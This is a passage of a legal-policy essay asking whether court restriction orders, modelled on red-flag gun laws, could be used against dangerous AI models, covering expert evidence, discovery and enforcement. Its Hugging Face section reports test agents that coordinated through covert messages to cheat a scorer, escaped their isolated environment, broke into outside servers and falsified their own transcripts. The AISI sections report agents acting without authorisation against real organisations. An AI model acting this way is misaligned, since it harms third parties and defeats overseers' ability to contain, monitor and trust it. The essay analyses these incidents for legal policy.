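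This is closer to what the attorney general has to prove about the water utility, but a defence lawyer could challenge it on several grounds. The models had no safeguards, no security staff were watching the network, and one important Windows protection was off. A mistake in the network's setup also gave the models an easier start than AISI had intended. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. Other details favour the state. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports Haigh's view that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, and AISI thought a bigger budget or a human helper could improve the results.

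The best test of whether high scores lead to real-world ability comes from biology. By 2025, leading models had outperformed experts on some written tests of laboratory knowledge. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt the main steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless stand-in for a dangerous one. Half the participants, chosen at random, could use AI models with their safety classifiers off, and the other half had only the ordinary internet.

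Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core steps (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The models often gave wrong genetic sequences, and participants in both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource.

A developer could use the trial to show that a model with expert-level test scores doesn't automatically enable novices to do a virologist's work, but not to prove that AI gave no help. So few people finished that the data are consistent with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or raising it more than 2.6 times. The AI group did better at growing cells, 68.8% against 55.3%, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, their best estimate was that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, again with a wide range.

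The trial used models from mid-2025. Models on sale by late 2026 were considerably more capable, so the trial is weak evidence about whether they are dangerous. A new trial of the same length would take eight weeks, but the attorney general has only three weeks.

### Incidents without a base rate

Evidence from real incidents isn't open to the objection that it came from a simulation. AISI caused one such incident when it ran a security challenge 122 times with live internet access. In 10 of those runs, an AI agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI responded that AISI had switched off Sol's cyber classifiers and deliberately enabled internet access. Those conditions don't excuse the model's behaviour, but they make the incident weaker evidence of how the version customers can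 buy would behave.

The red-flag calculation began with a base rate for the people named in petitions, but no comparable group of AI models exists. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that older high-risk industries developed their safety practices by learning from accidents, whereas AI developers must prepare for dangers that have not yet appeared.

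An expert could try to build a group anyway. Suppose she counts 50 advanced models and finds that none has caused a catastrophe. If each had carried a 6% chance of causing one, the probability of seeing none would still be about

0.94⁵⁰ ≈ 4.5%.

A clean record for 50 models barely rules out a 6% risk per model, and it can't distinguish a 1% risk from no risk. Using that record to predict another model's risk also means assuming that the models are alike. In AISI's supply-chain test, the attack rate went from zero to 6% to 29% over three OpenAI models, so a judge who used the older two to predict the newest would have badly underestimated its rate.

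Experts can measure how often a single model does something in repeated trials. That tells a court how often the behavior occurs in the test, but not how often it would occur outside it.

### Would a judge hear the experts?

An expert has to get past the rules of evidence before her forecast counts for anything. Federal Rule of Evidence 702 requires the side calling her to show that, more likely than not, her testimony will help decide the case, has enough data behind it, and applies reliable methods reliably. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a case about whether an anti-nausea drug caused birth defects, the U.S. Supreme Court told judges to consider:

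- whether anyone can test the expert's theory, and has done so;
- whether other scientists have reviewed it;
- its error rate, and the standards for applying it; and
- whether scientists in the field generally accept it.

AISI's supply-chain test would do reasonably well on the first of these, since other researchers could repeat it if OpenAI gave them the unfiltered model. It would do worst on the error rate, because nobody knows how often a simulated attack predicts a real one.

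AISI's researchers could probably testify about what the model did. An expert who then predicted attacks by the released product would face an objection based on *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997). Robert Joiner, an electrician, blamed his lung cancer on chemicals called PCBs. His experts relied partly on studies in which infant mice developed tumours after researchers injected them with huge doses. The Supreme Court let the trial judge exclude that testimony because there was "too great an analytical gap" between the data and the conclusion. A developer would argue that tests of a model without classifiers, like the mouse studies, differ too much from real conditions to support the expert's prediction.

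The 2026 suits are in state courts, whose rules on expert testimony vary. Florida's supreme court adopted the *Daubert* approach in 2019. California judges also exclude speculative expert testimony. In *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012), the state's highest court upheld the exclusion of expert testimony that a small dental-implant company would have become a world leader and earned between $200 million and over $1 billion. California separately requires new scientific techniques to be generally accepted by scientists.

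These rules are less of an obstacle early in a case. Judges deciding on a temporary injunction commonly accept evidence they would exclude at trial, and a judge sitting without a jury has less reason to exclude weak expert testimony, since she can give it little weight. Courts have also admitted very poor forecasts of danger. In *Barefoot v. Estelle* (1983), a Texas death-penalty case, psychiatrists who had never examined Thomas Barefoot testified that he would be violent again. The American Psychiatric Association told the U.S. Supreme Court that such long-term predictions were wrong about two times in three. The justices allowed the testimony anyway, reasoning that cross-examination could expose its faults. That decision came before *Daubert*, but it suggests the attorney general's experts may be allowed to testify even if their forecasts are unreliable.

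### Who has to hand over the evidence?

Once a lawsuit begins, each side can demand relevant documents from the other and question its employees under oath, a process called discovery. The attorney general could ask the developer for its test logs, its classifiers' failure rates and access to the model. The developer could ask the judge to keep trade secrets confidential, but it usually couldn't withhold them. Discovery normally takes months, so with a release three weeks away the attorney general would need a court order to speed it up. State attorneys general can often demand documents under consumer protection laws before they sue, which would save her some time.

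She could also subpoena the outside testers. METR evaluated Sol under a confidentiality agreement that would have let OpenAI block conclusions based on non-public information, but a private agreement like this doesn't normally defeat a subpoena. METR says OpenAI's review didn't change its conclusions, though it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. AISI is harder to subpoena because it belongs to a foreign government, so an American court may have its published report but no witness for OpenAI's lawyers to cross-examine.

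Disclosure laws give the state less information than one might expect. According to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, by the legal research group LawAI, OpenAI told European regulators about the Hugging Face intrusion but not the RubyGems incident. It was arguably unclear whether the law required either report. Under California's SB 53, three of the four kinds of reportable incident require that death, injury or other very serious harm has already occurred, and the developer's description of the event need only be "short and plain". LawAI wants California to give its emergency-services agency power to compel records and testimony and to make developers preserve evidence for five years. Until then, the number of reported incidents may be low only because developers didn't have to report the rest.

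### Is an executive's warning an admission?

A developer's formal findings about its own model can be strong evidence. OpenAI concluded that Astra met the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability after the model built an attack that took control of a computer when its browser opened a malicious file. OpenAI would have difficulty arguing in court that the model lacks dangerous abilities, so it would instead defend its safeguards, which the finding doesn't cover.

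Developers' safety frameworks, which set such thresholds, are less useful than they look. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve of them against 65 criteria drawn partly from aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's 34%. Many commitments used vague terms such as "severe" or "as appropriate", so it is difficult to prove that a company broke them.

Executives' warnings are even vaguer. Dario Amodei has estimated a one-in-four chance that AI's future goes very badly. The federal rules let one side use the other side's own statements against it, even if they weren't confessions and the speaker had no first-hand knowledge. Amodei speaks for Anthropic, so the nonprofits could probably use his estimate against the company. Against Google or Meta, it would be hearsay, an out-of-court statement offered to prove what it asserts, which judges generally exclude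 at trial. Jacob Coxon had already left both OpenAI and Anthropic when he accused them of gambling with people's lives, so his remark probably doesn't count as either company's statement, and he would have to testify.

But a court that admits Amodei's estimate doesn't have to believe it, and Anthropic can dispute it. The estimate covers AI in general, so if 100 future models shared the 25% risk equally, each would carry only about 0.3%. Amodei has also not shown a method that an expert could defend under Rule 702. The estimate is better evidence of what Anthropic knew than of any one model's danger. That knowledge matters if the claim is negligence or if the company told customers that its products were safe.

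A narrower statement about one model would be much stronger evidence. In September 2026, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for telling users accurately what it had done, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. She was speaking for the company about a model it had tested, but she was explaining why OpenAI wasn't releasing it, so a court would have had no release to stop.

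## Would a restriction order work against software?

Even if the attorney general proves her case, the judge has to write an order that makes the water utility safer. This is easier with guns. In the Denver case, the police know who the respondent is, can count his guns, and can search the places where he might keep them. People still evade the orders, as the California father did when he surrendered only three of his ten guns.

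A red-flag order also doesn't have to identify a particular gun. It names the brother and bars him from having any, so it covers the rifle he might buy tomorrow. An order that barred a developer from having any model would put the company out of business, so the judge has to specify which models the order covers.

### Which model does the order cover?

An order against "Model 4" might not cover a Model 4.1 that can do all the same things. A developer can rename a model, or retrain it slightly and give it a new version number. It can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples of a particular task, or distil it, which means training a smaller model to imitate it.

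The government restricted Fable 5 in June and allowed a new version in July. That version, released on 1 July, added a classifier but kept the same core model, according to The Tech Portal. For a hosted model, the judge should probably restrict the whole product, because the developer can make it safer without retraining the model. For a planned release of weights, the order has to cover the weights, because anyone who downloads them can run them without the classifiers.

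An order could identify a model in several ways.

| The order covers | What it misses | What it covers needlessly |
|---|---|---|
| A name or version number | The same model under a new name | Very little |
| An exact set of weights | A copy with tiny changes | Very little |
| The model and anything derived from it | An equally dangerous model trained separately | Harmless small models trained on its answers |
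| Any model above a score on a named test | Models that underperform on the test | Models that score well but have good safeguards |

Combining the last two would avoid most of these problems. In the water-utility case, the order could cover the tested model and any model derived from it that can still carry out most of the simulated attack. The developer would test the derived models under outside supervision and hand over the results. The order wouldn't cover models the developer trained separately, but the developer would have to give the attorney general 14 days' notice before releasing one that carried out most of the attack in the same test. She could then ask the judge to extend the order to that model, and she would still have the burden of proof.

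Patent judges have had to decide when an order covers a redesigned product. A jury found that EchoStar's video recorders infringed TiVo's patent, and a judge ordered the company to disable recording on most of the machines its customers already had. EchoStar changed the software instead. In *TiVo v. EchoStar* (2011), the federal appeals court for patent cases told judges to ask whether the redesign had significantly changed the features that made the original product infringe. The party alleging a violation must prove by clear and convincing evidence that the new product is not more than "colorably different" from the old one, and that it also infringes. Under a similar rule for AI, a new version that could still break into control systems would violate the order, even if the developer had changed everything else.

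### How long before others catch up?

A developer can switch off a hosted model within hours, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. It may also need its cloud partners to act, since Amazon, Google and Microsoft offered Fable 5 too. Nobody can recall published weights, even if a judge makes the big download sites remove them.

Open-weight models also limit how long an order against a hosted model helps, because an attacker who loses access can wait for an equally capable open-weight model. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated that wait using an index that combines many tests of ability. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the leading model had not been significantly better. The lag averaged four months, or six months when Epoch required the open-weight model's estimated score to be higher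 than the earlier leading model's.

The true lag may be longer. Epoch notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers aim at the public ones, and that leading companies don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the gap is almost twice what public tests show. The lag also varies by task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. None of these figures measures the ability to attack a water utility, so the attorney general would need an expert to estimate that lag separately.

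The lag affects how much evidence of danger should justify an order. Suppose, as before, that wrongly allowing a dangerous model for a year is nine times as bad as wrongly restricting a safe one for a year. The threshold is then 10% if the order prevents all the harm. If attackers can switch to an equally capable open-weight model after four months, a year-long order prevents only about a third of the harm, and the threshold rises to

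*R* / (*R* + ⅓ × 9*R*) = 25%.

A four-month order prevents the same harm at a third of the cost, so its threshold is 10% again. This assumes that the judge issues the order when the model is released. If the attorney general wins her case four months later, the order may not stop any attackers who are willing to switch to another model.

A delay of a few months can still be valuable. If the utility repairs its control systems in that time, the repairs will also protect it against the open-weight model that arrives later. The order therefore does more good if somebody uses the delay to prepare, and a judge could ask the state how it plans to do so.

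### A year-long order and a seven-week lead

A rifle is about as dangerous at the end of a year-long gun order as at the start, but AI models become outdated much faster. Epoch AI counted 17 models that took the top place on its index between February 2024 and June 2026, and they held it for a median of about seven weeks. At that rate, about seven new leaders would appear during a year-long order.

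The count somewhat exaggerates the turnover, because Epoch treats any increase in score as a change of leader, even one within the margin of error. Fast turnover is fairly recent. GPT-4 led for 352 days before Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, and no model since then has led for 100 days.

A model that could break into the utility in January can probably still do so in December, even if newer models have overtaken it, unless the utility has improved its defences. But by December an attacker may have several other models to choose from, so the order protects the utility less. It also costs the developer less, because many customers would have moved to a newer model anyway. Both effects favour the renewable 90-day order suggested earlier, since the leading model would change about twice in that time.

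Courts may struggle to keep up with the pace of new models. About seven weeks after Uthmeier filed the September motion against OpenAI, the Florida judge had not ruled on it. A typical leading model holds its lead for about that long.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

An AI model can cause harm during internal testing, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The attorney general wants to stop a release, assuming that the danger begins when customers get the model.

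OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws. According to its technical report on the incident, it ran the test without the safeguards in customers' versions because it wanted to know the models' full abilities. It relied on isolated environments to contain the agents. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The other model involved was GPT-5.6 Sol, running with reduced safeguards.

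Many of the test's 898 tasks may have been impossible, since 198 had never been solved by any model despite many attempts. OpenAI had trained the research model to be very persistent, and when agents couldn't solve a task properly, they often looked for ways to cheat. They found they could leave messages for each other in a shared service that supplied software packages. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in these messages.

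In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), of METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. The agents wanted to fool the program that scored the test, and thought Hugging Face might hold clues about how that program worked. About 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators concluded that these agents knew the attack was out of scope and unethical, but took part because it would help the others cheat.

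The agents reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in the package service. They then broke into Hugging Face's systems using flaws in those systems and login credentials that users had accidentally exposed online. Between 11 and 13 July they ran commands on 41 of the company's servers, gained administrator control of part of its infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories.

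Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing whose agents were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI connected its own agents to the attack on 20 July and announced this on 21 July. Until then, an attorney general seeking an emergency order wouldn't have known which company to name.

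A ban on public release would not have prevented the intrusion. OpenAI's later tests suggest that the public versions were safer than the internal ones. OpenAI found that a model's tendency to attack outside systems could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and controls used in ChatGPT. This result is preliminary and comes from the company responsible for the incident, but it is plausible because OpenAI had deliberately removed safeguards for the test.

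An order against internal use could have worked, if a judge had known enough to issue one. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs of trouble. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board and agents getting forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring alert led staff to agents in the same kind of test, but the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July, OpenAI discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of the package service. It took the service offline, made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July, but the agents were on the internet again the next day.

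All this evidence was inside OpenAI, so the attorney general couldn't have used it unless an employee had come forward or a law had required the company to report such incidents before anyone outside was hurt. For this kind of danger, a duty to report early may be more useful than a power to ban releases.

The intrusion also matters for the water-utility case. If the judge delays the release so that testers can try to get past the repaired safeguards, the developer will keep running a dangerous model in tests, possibly with some safeguards off. The order should therefore specify how the developer must isolate and monitor the model during testing. Bonta's suit against OpenAI, which concerns the company's testing practices, addresses the cause of the Hugging Face attack more directly than the requests to stop new releases do.

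### Who else loses when a model goes offline

Suspending a model affects everyone who uses it. Fable 5's customers lost it for nearly three weeks because Anthropic couldn't reliably check their nationality. The law firm Steptoe warned lawyers in its publication *The Weekly Inference* that a government order could take away the AI they use in their practice. But Anthropic kept its other models running, so many customers had a substitute, even if a worse one.

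When a model is suspended, attackers can switch to a substitute, just as customers can. The closer other models come to matching the suspended one, the less the order harms customers and the less it protects the public. A judge should therefore be suspicious if the state argues that customers can easily switch but attackers can't.

A restriction order may take a useful tool away from companies defending their computers. After the July attack, Hugging Face's investigators tried to analyse it with hosted models, but the safeguards couldn't distinguish them from an attacker, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI. They switched to GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, and ran it on Hugging Face's own hardware. It helped them reconstruct a timeline of about 17,600 events without sending the stolen credentials in their logs to another company.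 The hosted models were still online, but suspending them would have left the investigators with the same problem, and restricting GLM 5.2 as well would have left them worse off. A judge could limit this harm by exempting known defenders from an order, much as Lutnick partially reopened Mythos 5 for approved organisations.

The investigators had good reasons to change models, but attackers could make the same move, and nobody could then watch what they asked. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that 1,000 people want to use a hosted model for an attack. Its safeguards stop 95% of them, and the others each have a 10% chance of success. The expected number of successful attacks is

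1,000 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 5.

Now a judge suspends the model. Suppose that 600 of them give up, and that 400 switch to a weaker open-weight model with no safeguards, where each has a 2% chance of success. The expected number is then

400 × 0.02 = 8.

The suspension has made things worse. But if testers had shown that the hosted model's safeguards stopped only half the attackers, leaving the model online would allow about 50 successful attacks, and suspending it would prevent 42 of them. Evidence that the safeguards fail therefore helps to prove the danger and also shows that an order is likely to reduce it.

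Suspending a model before its release avoids much of the harm that a suspension would cause users, since nobody depends on the model yet. This gives the attorney general a reason to act before the three weeks are up, even though her evidence would be better later.

### How would a judge know that the developer had stopped?

Anyone can check whether a public model is offline by trying to use it. It is harder to check whether a developer has stopped using a model internally, and even the developer may not know.

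After the July attack, OpenAI tried to shut down the whole family of research models behind it. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work with those models had stopped. Six days later, OpenAI found another checkpoint, a saved version of a model's weights, and shut that down too. It had missed this copy even though it controlled the computers and had strong reasons to find them all. A judge should therefore expect an honest developer to miss a checkpoint occasionally, and could require an inventory at the start to make later discoveries easier to assess.

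The shutdown also shows why an order can't rely on the word "family". On 19 July, agents running a different internal model had regained administrator access to the package service, using material left over from the earlier break-in. OpenAI says this model belonged to the same family as GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September, but was distinct because its later training was different. An order against the whole family could have stopped Astra's release, while an order against the model alone would not have affected Astra. To choose between the two orders, a judge would have to know whether the behaviour came from the training the models shared.

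It is fairly easy to verify that a developer has stopped all training. A large training run uses thousands of chips for weeks, which should show up in electricity use and, if the developer rents the chips, in a cloud provider's bills. But a judge who orders a developer to stop training one model while it trains others can't rely on those records. The chips look equally busy whether or not the developer obeys, so somebody has to examine the developer's internal records of what each job was doing.

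The outside investigation at OpenAI gives some idea of what an inspection would take. Wijk and colleagues worked at the company for a total of six days and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they say they disclosed any removal that mattered to their conclusions. They did not check the company's repairs. METR says a full investigation of an AI agent's misbehaviour could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Checking whether a model is running should be much quicker than explaining why it misbehaved, but an inspector would need similar access. A court order would also have to prevent the developer from deciding what the judge could see.

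The records may also be unreliable. Many of the agents in the July attack tried to falsify the transcripts of their actions. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. The agents were trying to fool the automated scorer rather than people, and OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Still, a judge would be wise to require that logs be kept on a separate system, where the developer's agents can't change them.

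For the water-utility model, a judge could appoint an independent monitor with access to those logs and make the developer pay the monitor's costs. A named executive could also swear each month that the company had obeyed the order. An executive who lied would risk prosecution for perjury, and the company could be held in contempt of court. None of this guarantees compliance, but a secret training run would require many engineers to keep quiet, and any of them could tell the monitor.

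### Why a leading model may be easier to reach than a gun

A restriction order should be easier to enforce against an advanced AI developer than against a gun owner. Americans own hundreds of millions of guns, and police may have to search houses, cars and sheds to find them. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI models. Their names and addresses are public, and they need large data centres that are very hard to hide. A judge can send an order to a developer's lawyers, and the public model can be offline that evening. If the developer resists, its cloud providers may be able to cut off the computers.

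Unlike a gun, a hosted model can also have logs that show how people have used it. The developer can often see which accounts sent dangerous requests and close them, so a judge could restrict a few users without affecting anyone else's access.

Most of these companies are American, which partly answers Thierer's worry about foreign developers. According to Epoch AI, every model that has led its index since 2023 came from the United States, and Chinese models trailed American ones by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. An American order can therefore cover the most capable models, though it can't stop a Chinese developer from eventually matching them. State courts may not have authority over every developer, but California's have authority over several of the largest.

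These advantages last only while the developer keeps control of the weights. If the developer publishes them or someone steals them, the police would have to find copies that fit on a few hard drives, held by people whose names they don't know.
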